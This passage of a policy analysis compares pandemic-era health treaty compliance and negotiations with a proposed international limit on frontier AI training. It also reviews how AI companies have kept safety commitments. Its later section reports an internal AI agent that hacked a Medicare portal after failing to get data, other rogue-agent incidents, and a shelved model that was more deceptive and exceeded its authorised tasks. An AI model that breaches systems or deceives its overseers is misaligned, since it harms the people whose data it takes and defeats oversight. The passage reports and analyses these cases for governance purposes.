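Weak capacity does not explain governments' conduct well. The early closures of 2020 were not concentrated in poor or badly prepared states, and governments that experts rated as more effective imposed their first restrictions sooner, when they should have been slower if weak capacity were the cause. There is some support for the explanation in Bickley and colleagues (2021), who found that highly globalised states were more likely to restrict travel, but less so if their governments were effective. The 2009 finding that democracies with weak laboratories were more likely to impose trade barriers also supports it.

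The United States is the hardest case to explain by a lack of capacity. It had the highest preparedness score in the world and announced its ban on travellers from China in January 2020, yet it did not offer testing to everyone with symptoms until 24 June, more than two months later than the median country. It had laboratories and plans, and some of its officials were pressing for a broader response.

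Weak health systems do not explain which governments broke with WHO's advice first. Still, many governments with weak systems were probably sincere about their fears, and some had few alternatives to closing their borders.

### Where frontier AI is developed

The capacity problem would take a different form under an AI limit, because few countries have developers it would restrict. Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable AI models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and 3 from European ones. Companies made nearly 90 percent of notable models worldwide. Three companies, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, make the most capable models, and Chinese developers are some months behind.

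Large computing clusters are similarly concentrated. In a 2025 dataset by Epoch AI, a research group, about 75 percent of the computing power was in the United States and about 15 percent in China. Companies owned around 80 percent of it, up from 40 percent in 2019. The dataset covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing, and Chinese clusters are hard to find, so the shares are approximate. If the country shares are roughly right, two governments have jurisdiction over about nine-tenths of the capacity an AI limit would need to cover.

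Neither of these governments is short of money or engineers. The finding about trust is also unlikely to apply to AI, because it concerned whether whole populations would change their behaviour, while a limit on training requires only a few companies to comply. The governments may lack the ability to see what those companies are doing and to judge it.

### What governments can see

Four governments have bodies that could do part of this work, with very different powers.

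| Body | Staff and money | Legal powers over developers | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States: Center for AI Standards and Innovation | A small office in the Commerce Department; Congress allowed its predecessor up to $10 million for 2024 | Set up without power to compel tests | By agreement with companies |
| Britain: AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year in 2025 | Set up without power to compel tests | By agreement, often before release |
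| EU: AI Office | Over 125 staff in 2025, working on all AI policy | Since August 2026 the Commission can demand documents, evaluate models, restrict them and impose fines | Can require access, including to source code |
| China: Cyberspace Administration, with a network of AI safety institutes | The network links existing institutes | Since 2023, compulsory security assessment and registration of many public services | Through the assessment |

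The strongest legal powers and the leading companies are in different places. The EU can require access to a model but has few frontier developers, and its authority over American companies depends largely on their wish to sell in Europe. The United States has most of the developers, but its specialist body began with a budget about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to make companies report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and clusters above a certain size. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a political decision that had little to do with a shortage of capacity.

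These bodies mostly examine models that companies intend to release, whereas an AI limit would apply to training. China's 2023 rules exempt models that a developer does not offer to the public, so a powerful system used only inside a company could escape assessment. The EU requires companies to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model intended for the European market will pass 10²⁵ FLOP. This is the closest existing duty to the one in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, but the threshold is ten times the draft's ceiling. Inspectors would also need skills that model testers may lack, such as tracking chips and reading training code.

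A government could hire such people within a year or two if it wanted to, although it would have to compete with AI companies' salaries. Such a delay is plausible at the start of an agreement but would become suspicious if it lasted in Washington or Beijing.

External evaluation would be worth copying in an agreement to limit frontier AI. Governments initially overrated their health capacities by a full level on a five-level scale, and they would have at least as much reason to overrate their supervision of AI companies. Outside experts could assess each party's inspectorate before the limit took effect. A good result would show only that a government was able to enforce the limit, and the American record in 2020 is a reason not to treat it as a forecast that the government would do so.

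### When capacity would become an obstacle

Weak capacity would matter much more if many more states hosted large clusters. Gulf monarchies are already buying chips for very large data centres, and other countries want their own. A state that rents land and electricity to a foreign company might have no officials who could tell what the machines were computing, much like a health ministry without a laboratory. A developer looking for weak supervision would have a reason to go there.

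A drop in the compute needed for training would have a similar effect. If algorithms kept tripling in efficiency each year for four years, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴. Some 380 Nvidia H100 chips could supply that in about five weeks, and dozens of governments would then have AI training to supervise.

The draft treaty's 120-day deadline for registering clusters could also cause noncompliance from the start, because it would apply to every member, however small its AI sector. Universities and companies in many countries, including some with no AI institute, own clusters above the 16-chip threshold. Many of those states would probably miss the deadline for the reasons Chayes and Chayes describe, and sanctions would do little to speed them up. A higher threshold for countries far from the frontier, or inspectors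 paid for by the United States and China, would help more.

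## Vaccines, export bans and the negotiations after the pandemic

Weak capacity explains little about which countries closed their borders first, but it largely determined which ones went without vaccines. Governments that could make medical goods, or pay for them in advance, kept most of the early supply. Other governments have since tried to write a guaranteed share of such goods into international law, and those negotiations are the best available evidence of what states will accept after a disaster that hurt all of them.

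### Export curbs and vaccine contracts

On 23 April 2020 the World Trade Organization (WTO) counted 80 countries and customs territories that had banned or restricted exports, mostly of masks, protective clothing, medicines and ventilators, because of the pandemic. Trade law generally forbids export bans but allows temporary ones to relieve a critical shortage, which gives governments about as much discretion as Article 43 of the IHR does. Governments that use the exception are supposed to inform the WTO, but only 39 of the 72 WTO members with restrictions had done so.

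Germany stopped exporting masks in early March, even to other members of the European Union, while Italy was asking them for help. Within two weeks the EU had introduced a joint licence requirement for exports to the rest of the world, and the national bans inside the bloc ended, so supplies moved between members again.

India restricted exports of hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that President Trump was promoting as a Covid treatment. On 6 April Trump said there might be retaliation, and India eased the restriction the next day. India may have been about to do so anyway, but this is one of very few episodes in the Covid record where a government faced a specific threat for breaking with cooperation. The threat came from a powerful customer, and no international body was involved.

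Rich governments bought vaccines before anyone knew which ones would work. In a 2020 *BMJ* study, Anthony So and Joshua Woo found that governments had reserved 7.48 billion doses from 13 manufacturers by mid-November. High-income countries, with 14 percent of the world's population, had reserved 51 percent of them. Japan, Australia and Canada had together reserved more than a billion doses, although they had less than 1 percent of known cases. Ordering several candidates was sensible insurance, and the money helped manufacturers expand before trials had finished. But early doses were scarce, so each contract also made other buyers wait longer.

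WHO, the vaccine alliance Gavi and the research funder CEPI set up COVAX, a joint purchasing scheme, to prevent this. It aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but did not reach one billion until January 2022. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. COVAX had delivered almost 2 billion doses when it closed at the end of 2023.

COVAX's largest single setback came when India held back vaccine exports to vaccinate its own people as its second wave began. COVAX relied heavily on the Serum Institute of India, which had supplied 28 million doses by late March 2021 and was due to supply up to 90 million more in March and April. By the end of June COVAX was short by about 190 million doses, and exports to the scheme resumed only in November. The Indian government had been willing to share, sending vaccines to dozens of countries,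 but it stopped when exports competed with vaccination at home, as Downs and colleagues' account of shallow cooperation would predict.

The International Health Regulations (IHR) said very little about vaccine sharing or export bans. They asked states to help each other "to the extent possible" but gave no country a right to vaccines. Article 43 mentions refusing the departure of goods, but only as a health measure, which the treaty defines as a procedure to prevent the spread of disease. A ban that keeps masks at home is hard to fit into that definition. The hoarding of 2020 and 2021 therefore did not breach the IHR, but it is evidence of how governments behave with a scarce good when they are restrained only by trade law with a loophole or by a voluntary pledge.

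The Indian case shows the risk of relying on a single supplier, and a limit on AI could face a similar risk. A scheme that limits training by controlling chips would depend on a handful of companies and the governments that host them, much as COVAX depended on one manufacturer. Those governments might cooperate for years and then change course in an emergency of their own.

### What states agreed to change in the Regulations

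The pandemic left the IHR with a reputation for weakness. In January 2022 the United States was the first to propose a broad rewrite, and other governments then submitted more than 300 proposals. On 1 June 2024 the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's members, adopted a much smaller set of amendments by consensus.

| Problem during Covid | What states accepted | What they did not accept |
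|---|---|---|
| One level of alarm for very different events | A "pandemic emergency", a higher level than the PHEIC | An earlier, lower alert |
| Governments ignored travel advice | The Director-General can help states in a dispute to consult each other | Tighter conditions in Article 43 |
| Poor countries waited for vaccines | Equity as a principle, and a duty on WHO to assess and ease access to health products | Firm duties on states, which remain subject to national law and available resources |
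| Poor countries lacked money for core capacities | A mechanism to coordinate existing funds | A new fund |
| No body followed up on compliance | A committee of all parties to support implementation | A body that could judge or penalise a state |

The changes are weakest where the breaches were most common. Negotiators left Article 43 almost as it was, although every government had departed from the travel advice. The changes also require governments to name a national authority to coordinate work on the treaty across ministries. Such an authority might have helped the Omani health official whose advice was overridden by an aviation decision, if it had any influence over the ministries that run airports.

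The United States and the European Union had wanted a stronger compliance body, but the version that passed followed a more political model that WHO's African members promoted. Many states with weak health systems had failed mainly on core capacities, which cost money they lacked. They could reasonably object to a body that would criticise poor laboratories more easily than vaccine hoarding, so their support for the political model was not necessarily an attempt to avoid scrutiny.

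The committee met for the first time from 31 August to 2 September 2026. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2026) records that nobody had produced draft terms of reference six weeks before the meeting, where the committee had to adopt them by consensus. The Commission set modest conditions, asking for orderly, cost-effective meetings and an observer's seat for the EU.

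The drafts that then circulated based the committee's work on collaboration and peer learning. Its topics would include border measures and whether states meet the treaty's administrative requirements, which might at least expose missing notifications. In *WHO: Draft ToR of IHR Implementation Committee*, Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar (2026), who write for the Third World Network, a group that campaigns for developing countries, objected that the committee would have no explicit power to oversee WHO itself. They also alleged that WHO had already neglected one of its new duties under the amended rules, because it declared an emergency over Ebola in 2026 but did not publish an assessment of whether the necessary medical products were available.

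### Opting out and leaving

Amendments to the IHR bind every party that does not reject them by a deadline, so the 2024 amendments came into force on 19 September 2025 without an international ratification campaign. Eleven states rejected them: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. Seven said they needed their parliaments' approval first and would withdraw the rejection afterwards. The Commission's July 2026 list no longer included Germany, probably because it had finished that process. The other four, including the United States, appear to have refused for political reasons.

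The United States thus proposed the rewrite and, about three and a half years later, rejected the result. The Biden administration made the proposals and joined the consensus on the amendments in 2024. President Trump began the withdrawal from WHO in January 2025, and in July the State Department and the health department formally rejected the amendments, as Aboulenein (2025) reported in *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules*. Secretaries Marco Rubio and Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said the rejection protected American sovereignty. According to the Reuters story, as carried by the Indonesian site Mutu Pelayanan Kesehatan, nothing in the amendments overrides national sovereignty. The twelve months' notice for leaving WHO ended in January 2026, when the American government declared the withdrawal complete.

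Capacity, cost and the text of the amendments explain little of Washington's attitude, because the amendments asked almost nothing of a rich country and had become weaker since Washington first proposed them. The change of government explains much more, and is the clearest case in the Covid record of domestic politics deciding a state's attitude to a health treaty. Leaving WHO need not end a state's duties under the 2005 text, since some parties to the IHR, such as Liechtenstein, are not WHO members. In practice, though, a government that has left WHO has fewer reasons to respond to its requests.

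A US president who negotiated an AI limit with China could not guarantee that the next president would keep it, and China's negotiators would have the US withdrawal from the WHO in mind when deciding how much to concede. The IHR's opt-out procedure would still be worth copying for technical updates, such as lowering the ceiling on training as algorithms improve. It worked for the IHR partly because most governments did not care enough to object, but the United States and China would examine every change to an AI limit.

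### The Pandemic Agreement and the price of samples

Negotiators put the harder questions in a separate treaty, the Pandemic Agreement. A special session of the World Health Assembly launched the talks in 2021, and members hoped to finish by May 2024. The talks stalled over differences between developed and developing countries, according to the NUS Centre for International Law's *The New IHR Amendments 2024* (2024). The disputed provisions covered pathogen sharing, intellectual property and technology transfer. WHO's members extended the deadline by a year and adopted the Agreement on 20 May 2025.

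States cannot yet sign the Pandemic Agreement. Habibi and Phelan (2025), in *Building the Ship while Sailing*, explain that it opens for signature only after members adopt an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, and enters into force only after 60 states ratify it. They add that many duties in the main text are soft, with clauses that defer to local laws and resources. The most concrete promise, which depends on the annex, is that participating manufacturers would set aside 20 percent of the vaccines, medicines and tests they were producing during a pandemic emergency, donating at least half of that share and providing the rest at affordable prices.

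The world made roughly 11 billion Covid vaccine doses in 2021. A fifth of them, about 2.2 billion, would have been slightly more than COVAX's target for the year and over twice what it delivered.

The bargain behind the annex is that a country with an outbreak quickly hands over the samples and genetic sequences that companies elsewhere need to make vaccines, and in return gets a guaranteed share of what the companies make. A similar dispute arose around the start of 2007, when Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to WHO after learning that an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to make a vaccine that Indonesians might not be able to afford. Habibi and Phelan note that the framework for pandemic influenza that followed took more than four years to negotiate, although it is not binding on states.

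In 2026, African states wanted a "federated" system in which countries or regions would keep control of samples and data, and companies would sign a contract with WHO before getting access. The EU wanted a "hybrid" system that would connect existing laboratories and open databases through common rules. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, finds that the two proposals have a good deal in common, including binding contracts, a WHO network of laboratories and a permanent identifier for each sample so that others can trace where it went.

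The two sides disagree about when a user's obligations should begin. In December 2025 more than 80 developing countries proposed standard contracts that would impose obligations as soon as a user gets access. The EU and other industrialised countries replied that this could slow early research, burden small companies and drive users to other sources. Developing countries have also asked for subscription payments from manufacturers, compulsory technology transfer and licences that let other companies make the products, as Sassmannshausen and Cullinan (2026) report in *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*. The EU's negotiator, Americo Zampetti, called this a "transactional approach" and complained that the annex was holding the main agreement hostage.

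Indonesia now speaks for the Group for Equity, an alliance of 33 mostly developing countries. Cullinan's *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (2026) quotes Indonesia's delegate, who acknowledges that others call the approach transactional but says there is "nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to". That is hard to dispute after what happened to COVAX.

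The reporting model is another reason to take the demand seriously, because a guaranteed supply of vaccines is a form of aid, and in the model more aid makes a government readier to report. But the supply works as an incentive only if it depends on reporting. Under the Agreement, WHO would distribute the products according to risk and need, so a country that hadn't reported an outbreak might still receive them. A country that reported its outbreak early would probably be among the first to receive them, which preserves part of the incentive.

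James Love of Knowledge Ecology International, a group that campaigns for access to medicines, doubts that countries gain much leverage by withholding pathogen samples, because companies can usually get the pathogen elsewhere (Love, 2026, *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*). Tracing which sequence went into which product may also be impractical. Love would instead attach the sharing duties to the authorisation and purchase of finished products, where he thinks governments have more reliable leverage over manufacturers. Cullinan (2026), *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, reports the reply from Pakistan, speaking for several Eastern Mediterranean states, that finding a sequence somewhere is different from having lawful and traceable access to it.

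Love seems right about leverage in a fast pandemic. The Covid virus had reached a dozen countries within weeks, and any of them could have supplied samples. Withholding samples works better for a disease confined to one region, as H5N1's human cases largely were in 2007. Neither approach addresses what stopped the Indian doses. COVAX already had a contract with the Serum Institute, but the Indian government still kept the vaccine at home. Such a contract binds the manufacturer, but the government where the factory stands can still stop a shipment, and the Agreement does not flatly prohibit export bans.

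On 22 May 2026, members extended that month's deadline for the annex to May 2027 (WHO, 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*) and told negotiators to include contracts that companies would sign with WHO. The September round was calm but produced no consensus. Although a large Ebola outbreak was under way in the Democratic Republic of Congo, several delegations told Ramakrishnan (2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*) that they saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. At the ninth round, from 2 to 13 November, the Brazilian co-chair saw considerable progress on both access and benefits, but there was still no agreement, and further rounds will follow from January to March (News.at, 2026, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*).

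### What states without frontier AI might ask for

Most countries will never train a frontier model, and by accepting an AI limit they would help preserve the lead of those that have. They would very likely ask for something in return, as they did in the negotiations over pathogens. How much they would get depends on what they could withhold, and some could withhold much more than others.

| Who | What they could withhold | What they might ask for |
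|---|---|---|
| Makers of chips and chip equipment, such as Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea | Hardware, and data on who bought it | Compensation for lost sales, or security guarantees |
| Hosts of large data centres, such as Gulf monarchies | Access for inspectors | Continued supplies of chips |
| Large markets without leading developers, such as the EU, India and Brazil | Permission to sell AI services | Access to the best permitted models, and a say in the rules |
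| Poorer states with little AI hardware | Their signature, and a promise not to host forbidden work | Cheap access to AI for health and education, and money for supervision |

These demands are inferences from what each group could offer. No government has proposed them as conditions for a training limit, because nobody has opened negotiations on one.

The poorer states would start from a weaker position in AI talks than in the pathogen talks. A dangerous virus can appear in any of them, so every other country needs their reports. An AI agreement would need little from a country with no large clusters, at least until falling hardware requirements made small sites dangerous. Love's point applies more strongly here, because the third group's leverage over developers comes from control of access to its markets. A government with hundreds of millions of users can make that access conditional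 on safety rules or affordable prices, even if it lacks laboratories.

Some benefits of AI would also be easier to share than vaccines. Britain or India could not use a dose that went to Ghana in March 2021, whereas copying a finished AI model costs almost nothing. But running the model for millions of people takes scarce chips, and handing over its weights would be risky because the recipient could modify the model or pass it on. Paid access through the developer's servers avoids much of that risk but leaves the recipient dependent on a foreign company. Governments that remember 2021 might not trust access that the supplier can cut off.

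China would be on both sides of this bargain. Buder lists it, with India and Brazil, as a member of the Group for Equity, which demands guaranteed benefits in the Geneva negotiations. In an AI negotiation, China would be one of the two states with the most to share. It might still support the others' demands, out of conviction or to win votes, and the United States would then face a request for technology transfer from its main rival.

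These demands need not delay the start of a limit. The draft by Scher and colleagues could begin with two members, whereas the Pandemic Agreement needs 60 ratifications. Negotiators got the Pandemic Agreement adopted by postponing the dispute over benefits to an annex, but the rest of the agreement has to wait for that annex. AI negotiators should be careful about copying this approach. If an AI agreement has to leave benefit-sharing for later, the limit should take effect in the meantime.

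### Whether a disaster would bring states together

Some people who want a limit on AI expect that a serious accident will make one possible. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, used Covid to question a version of this hope in a 2020 essay, *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*. Takeoff is the period in which AI becomes powerful enough to transform the world. If it is slow, optimists expect institutions to learn from weaker systems, notice warning signs and agree in time that there is a problem. Krakovna argued that institutions had all of these advantages with Covid and that most wasted them. They had experience from SARS, and Western governments had about a month's notice while the virus spread in China, yet in March 2020 many people still compared it to flu.

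The record partly supports this. Most governments did neglect cheap precautions such as stocks of protective equipment, but some learned more than others. After a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, South Korea changed its law so that it could approve tests quickly in an emergency, and it was testing widely in February 2020. Governments everywhere learned little about border measures, and repeated their January 2020 reaction when Omicron appeared in November 2021.

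Once governments were frightened, they acted quickly and spent heavily, so "warnings go unheeded" is too simple a summary. Nearly all of them had restricted their borders by early April 2020, about fourteen weeks after Wuhan's first public bulletin. The first volunteers received a trial vaccine on 16 March 2020, some nine weeks after the genome was published, and governments committed billions to products that might have failed. But they had neglected to prepare beforehand, and they neglected joint action even after they agreed about the danger. They imposed most of the export curbs in March and April 2020, when hardly any government still thought the virus was harmless, and signed the vaccine contracts later.

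People who are more hopeful about limits on AI point out, among other differences, that fewer people would have to cooperate. Slowing a virus requires whole populations to change their behaviour, but a training limit would restrict only a few companies. That would make enforcement easier within a country, but it helps less between countries. Vaccine supply also depended on a small number of governments and, by So and Woo's count, 13 manufacturers, and those governments still put their own populations first.

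Another difference is that developers lose money when their products misbehave, so they have a reason to fix faults as they appear. This motive may well lead to fixes for failures that customers notice, but it would not make a company or a government give up a lead. The Covid record provides no evidence of how well it works for faults that stay hidden until a system is very capable.

The outlook for AI is worse in some ways. Unlike the virus, which nobody was making money from, AI is the business of some of the world's largest companies, and they would lobby against a limit even after an accident. Airlines and tourism companies failed to keep borders open in 2020, which shows that a frightened government can override a powerful industry, but those companies expected to reopen within months. An AI disaster might also harm only one country. In February 2020, when almost all known cases were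 in China, other governments mainly restricted Chinese travellers. After an AI disaster abroad, the equivalent response would be to block the foreign model and let domestic companies carry on.

A disaster would therefore probably lead to quick national measures, and any joint limit would come much later. Governments' responses to the AI incidents of 2026 are a more direct test of this, though none of those incidents did damage on the scale of a pandemic.

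A 2026 paper from Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, argues that a crisis helps only if governments have drafted agreements beforehand. The history of the IHR fits this well. WHO's members asked for a revision of the old rules in 1995 and made slow progress for eight years. SARS struck in 2003, and the new text was ready by May 2005. The 2024 amendments also started from an existing treaty and took about two and a half years from the first American proposal to adoption. The Pandemic Agreement had no existing treaty to build on. It has taken twice as long and still has not opened for signature.

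Speed matters because a new government may reject what its predecessor negotiated. If the Assembly had adopted the American proposals in May 2022, they would have taken effect in about mid-2024 under the procedure of the time. To escape them, a new administration would have had to withdraw from a treaty already in force, whereas rejecting an amendment before the deadline took only a letter.

A draft does not settle a dispute over who pays, though. The negotiators in Geneva have had model contracts since December 2025 and two full designs since the summer of 2026, and they still disagree about what a company owes and when. A finished text does not ensure compliance either. The IHR were in force in January 2020, and compliance with the travel advice still collapsed. To prepare for an AI crisis, governments would have to agree in advance on the penalties and the division of benefits, which they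 find easiest to postpone.

An AI limit would have to be negotiated faster than the health rules were. Almost seven years separate the PHEIC declaration in January 2020 from the session of November 2026. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, the computation needed to train a given model would fall by a factor of more than 1,700 in that time. A ceiling on computation proposed at the start would have to be 1,700 times lower by the end to prevent the same model from being trained.

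## How AI commitments have been kept so far

AI companies and governments have made promises about AI since 2023, and some of those promises have now come due. None of them was a limit on training, and most came from companies rather than states. Regulators can fine a company, and it cannot claim sovereignty, but it can change its own policy without a parliament's approval. Most of the promises were voluntary, so breaking them had few consequences beyond damage to reputation. This record is small, but its advantage over the Covid record is that it concerns the developers and the two governments that an AI limit would have to restrain.

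### Audits of company promises

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple made the same commitments in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks and protect model weights from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the text into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for all 16 companies, using only what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored the 480 answers separately and agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

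The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, and Apple came last with 13. A "no" means that the team found no adequate public evidence. The company may still have kept its promise, because only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. Some of the scoring was generous. Companies whose models produce no pictures or sound automatically passed most of the questions about labelling AI-generated pictures and sound. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse.

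The differences between the commitments are more informative than the average. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps them market the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement for giving the government non-public information. On protecting model weights, the average score was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero. Companies have a decent reason not to disclose their security measures, but at least one company publicly met the standard for each question on weights, so the others could probably have disclosed more than they did. Downs and colleagues would expect this pattern, in which parties keep the promises that require little change.

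Companies that signed in July 2023 scored an average of 69 percent in the audit, against 45 percent for those that signed in September. The early signatories had slightly longer to publish evidence, but Wang and colleagues think they more likely scored higher because their existing practices already matched the commitments. If so, the promises may have changed little. The audit cannot show what effect they had because nobody recorded what the companies were doing beforehand, and the White House set up no way to monitor them afterwards.

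The other large set of promises dates from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Twenty companies eventually agreed that by the next summit, in February 2025, they would each publish a safety framework setting out the level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. By November 2025, eight of the 20 had published no framework, including all three Chinese signatories (MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI), according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Three companies are too few to conclude much about China, and DeepSeek had not signed.

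In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which they think may be natural in so young a field. The bigger problem for measuring compliance is that the commitments were often too vague for an outsider to determine whether a company had kept them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes that companies hire outside reviewers, which Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already promised to do. Governments tended to overrate their own health systems, which is some reason to prefer outside review to self-assessment.

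California has since made these frameworks partly binding. Under SB 53, in force since January 2026, a large developer must publish a framework and can be fined up to $1 million for each failure to follow it. The company still writes the framework and can amend it, provided it publishes its reasons within 30 days. Article 43 of the IHR gives governments similar latitude.

### Reporting: the Medicare breach

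In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal AI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency and then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It read program files and settings and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs most of what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

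| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the cyber-intelligence agency |
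| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of it |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details |

OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to find the breach, and found it only because an earlier incident had prompted it to search records of billions of test and training runs. It then waited at least 29 days before telling anyone in Australia. The company wanted to finish its investigation first and later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on press reports and OpenAI's own account. The acting prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September and said Altman had not mentioned the breach.

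Wuhan's delay had the same two parts. OpenAI's reason for waiting resembles the possible excuse that Chinese officials wanted to check the genome before releasing it, and it is no better coming from a company. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said it had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). His own government then took nine days to pass the news from an inbox to his office. The IHR require every state to have an office that WHO can reach at any hour, but no equivalent existed for an AI company with bad news to report.

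The reporting laws would probably not have helped Australia.

| Rule | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| IHR, Article 6 | 24 hours after the state assesses the event | WHO |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A state agency |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | 2 to 15 days after the company becomes aware, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office |

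OpenAI's email would have missed all of these deadlines if they ran from 12 August. But the breach injured nobody, and both AI laws mostly require reports only after serious harm, so their deadlines probably did not apply. Even if one did apply, OpenAI would have reported to officials in Sacramento or Brussels, and no treaty obliged the American government to pass the report on to Canberra.

OpenAI had nonetheless published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October, most of which occurred in May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Several months therefore often passed between an incident and its publication, though OpenAI may have told those affected earlier. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many cases its search found. Outsiders also can't tell whether a company that has published no cases has well-behaved agents or hasn't looked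 for misbehavior.

The reporting model does not easily explain the disclosures. Australia had not noticed the intrusion, so the chance of discovery looked small, and OpenAI could expect no aid in return. A company that cared only about the immediate losses would have said nothing. OpenAI may have expected that staff would leak the news or that investigators would eventually find it. Its July disclosure that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, may be a more important reason. Malani and Laxminarayan argued that a country already under suspicion has less to lose by reporting, and by August OpenAI was in that position. Companies that nobody suspects have more to lose, so this episode is poor evidence of how they would act.

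### Holding back: a dropped pledge and a shelved model

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind what the models could do. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It argued that if one careful developer stops while less careful ones carry on, the world may end up less safe. This is a fair description of a cooperation problem, but it was equally true in 2023. By 2026 the promise had probably become harder to keep, because Anthropic's models had come much closer to the abilities it covered.

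The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the organisers of a critical statement with more than 1,000 signatures cite this reversal. Their complaint about the promise is reasonable, since a pledge that lapses when rivals advance gave outsiders less assurance than it appeared to. But the change was public and came with reasons, so it was closer to withdrawing from a treaty than to cheating on one.

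By contrast, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, having planned to release the model in October. Saachi Jain, who leads its safety work, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

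This is real restraint, but OpenAI gave up only some weeks of sales, since it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A company with no interest in catastrophic risk might also have delayed the model, because an agent that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product. OpenAI had also already trained the model, whereas an AI limit would have to stop a developer before that point, when nobody yet knows whether the result will be dangerous and the possible gain looks largest.

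Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has also allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. So two of the leading developers have said, in effect, that their restraint depends on what others do. If they mean it, they are in the situation Roussel and colleagues call "trust", where each would pause if it could be sure the other would too, and a binding limit with inspections would give them that assurance. The record so far fits this reading, but it also fits a sceptic's view that a promise to stop if everyone else stops is easy to make when nobody expects everyone else to stop.

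*The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI came close to agreeing earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models, but did not. Public models are the easiest thing to let a rival check, because the rival can already use them. Inspecting a training run would be far more intrusive.

### An antitrust suit over slowing down

Companies that want to slow AI development together face a legal problem with no parallel in the health rules. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development.

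American law forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce, and successful plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. The suit may well fail, because a court will want evidence of an agreement, and executives who say similar things in public have not necessarily made one. It could still deter joint discussions before any judgment, because lawyers who fear triple damages will tell executives to stay out of them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

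The IHR bind governments, and travellers could not sue governments for conspiring over border policy. Agreements between AI developers, however, can raise antitrust questions. The closest Covid precedent is encouraging. In March 2020 the American antitrust agencies promised to answer within seven days when companies asked whether a joint Covid project was lawful. The agencies could make a similar offer to AI developers without new legislation.

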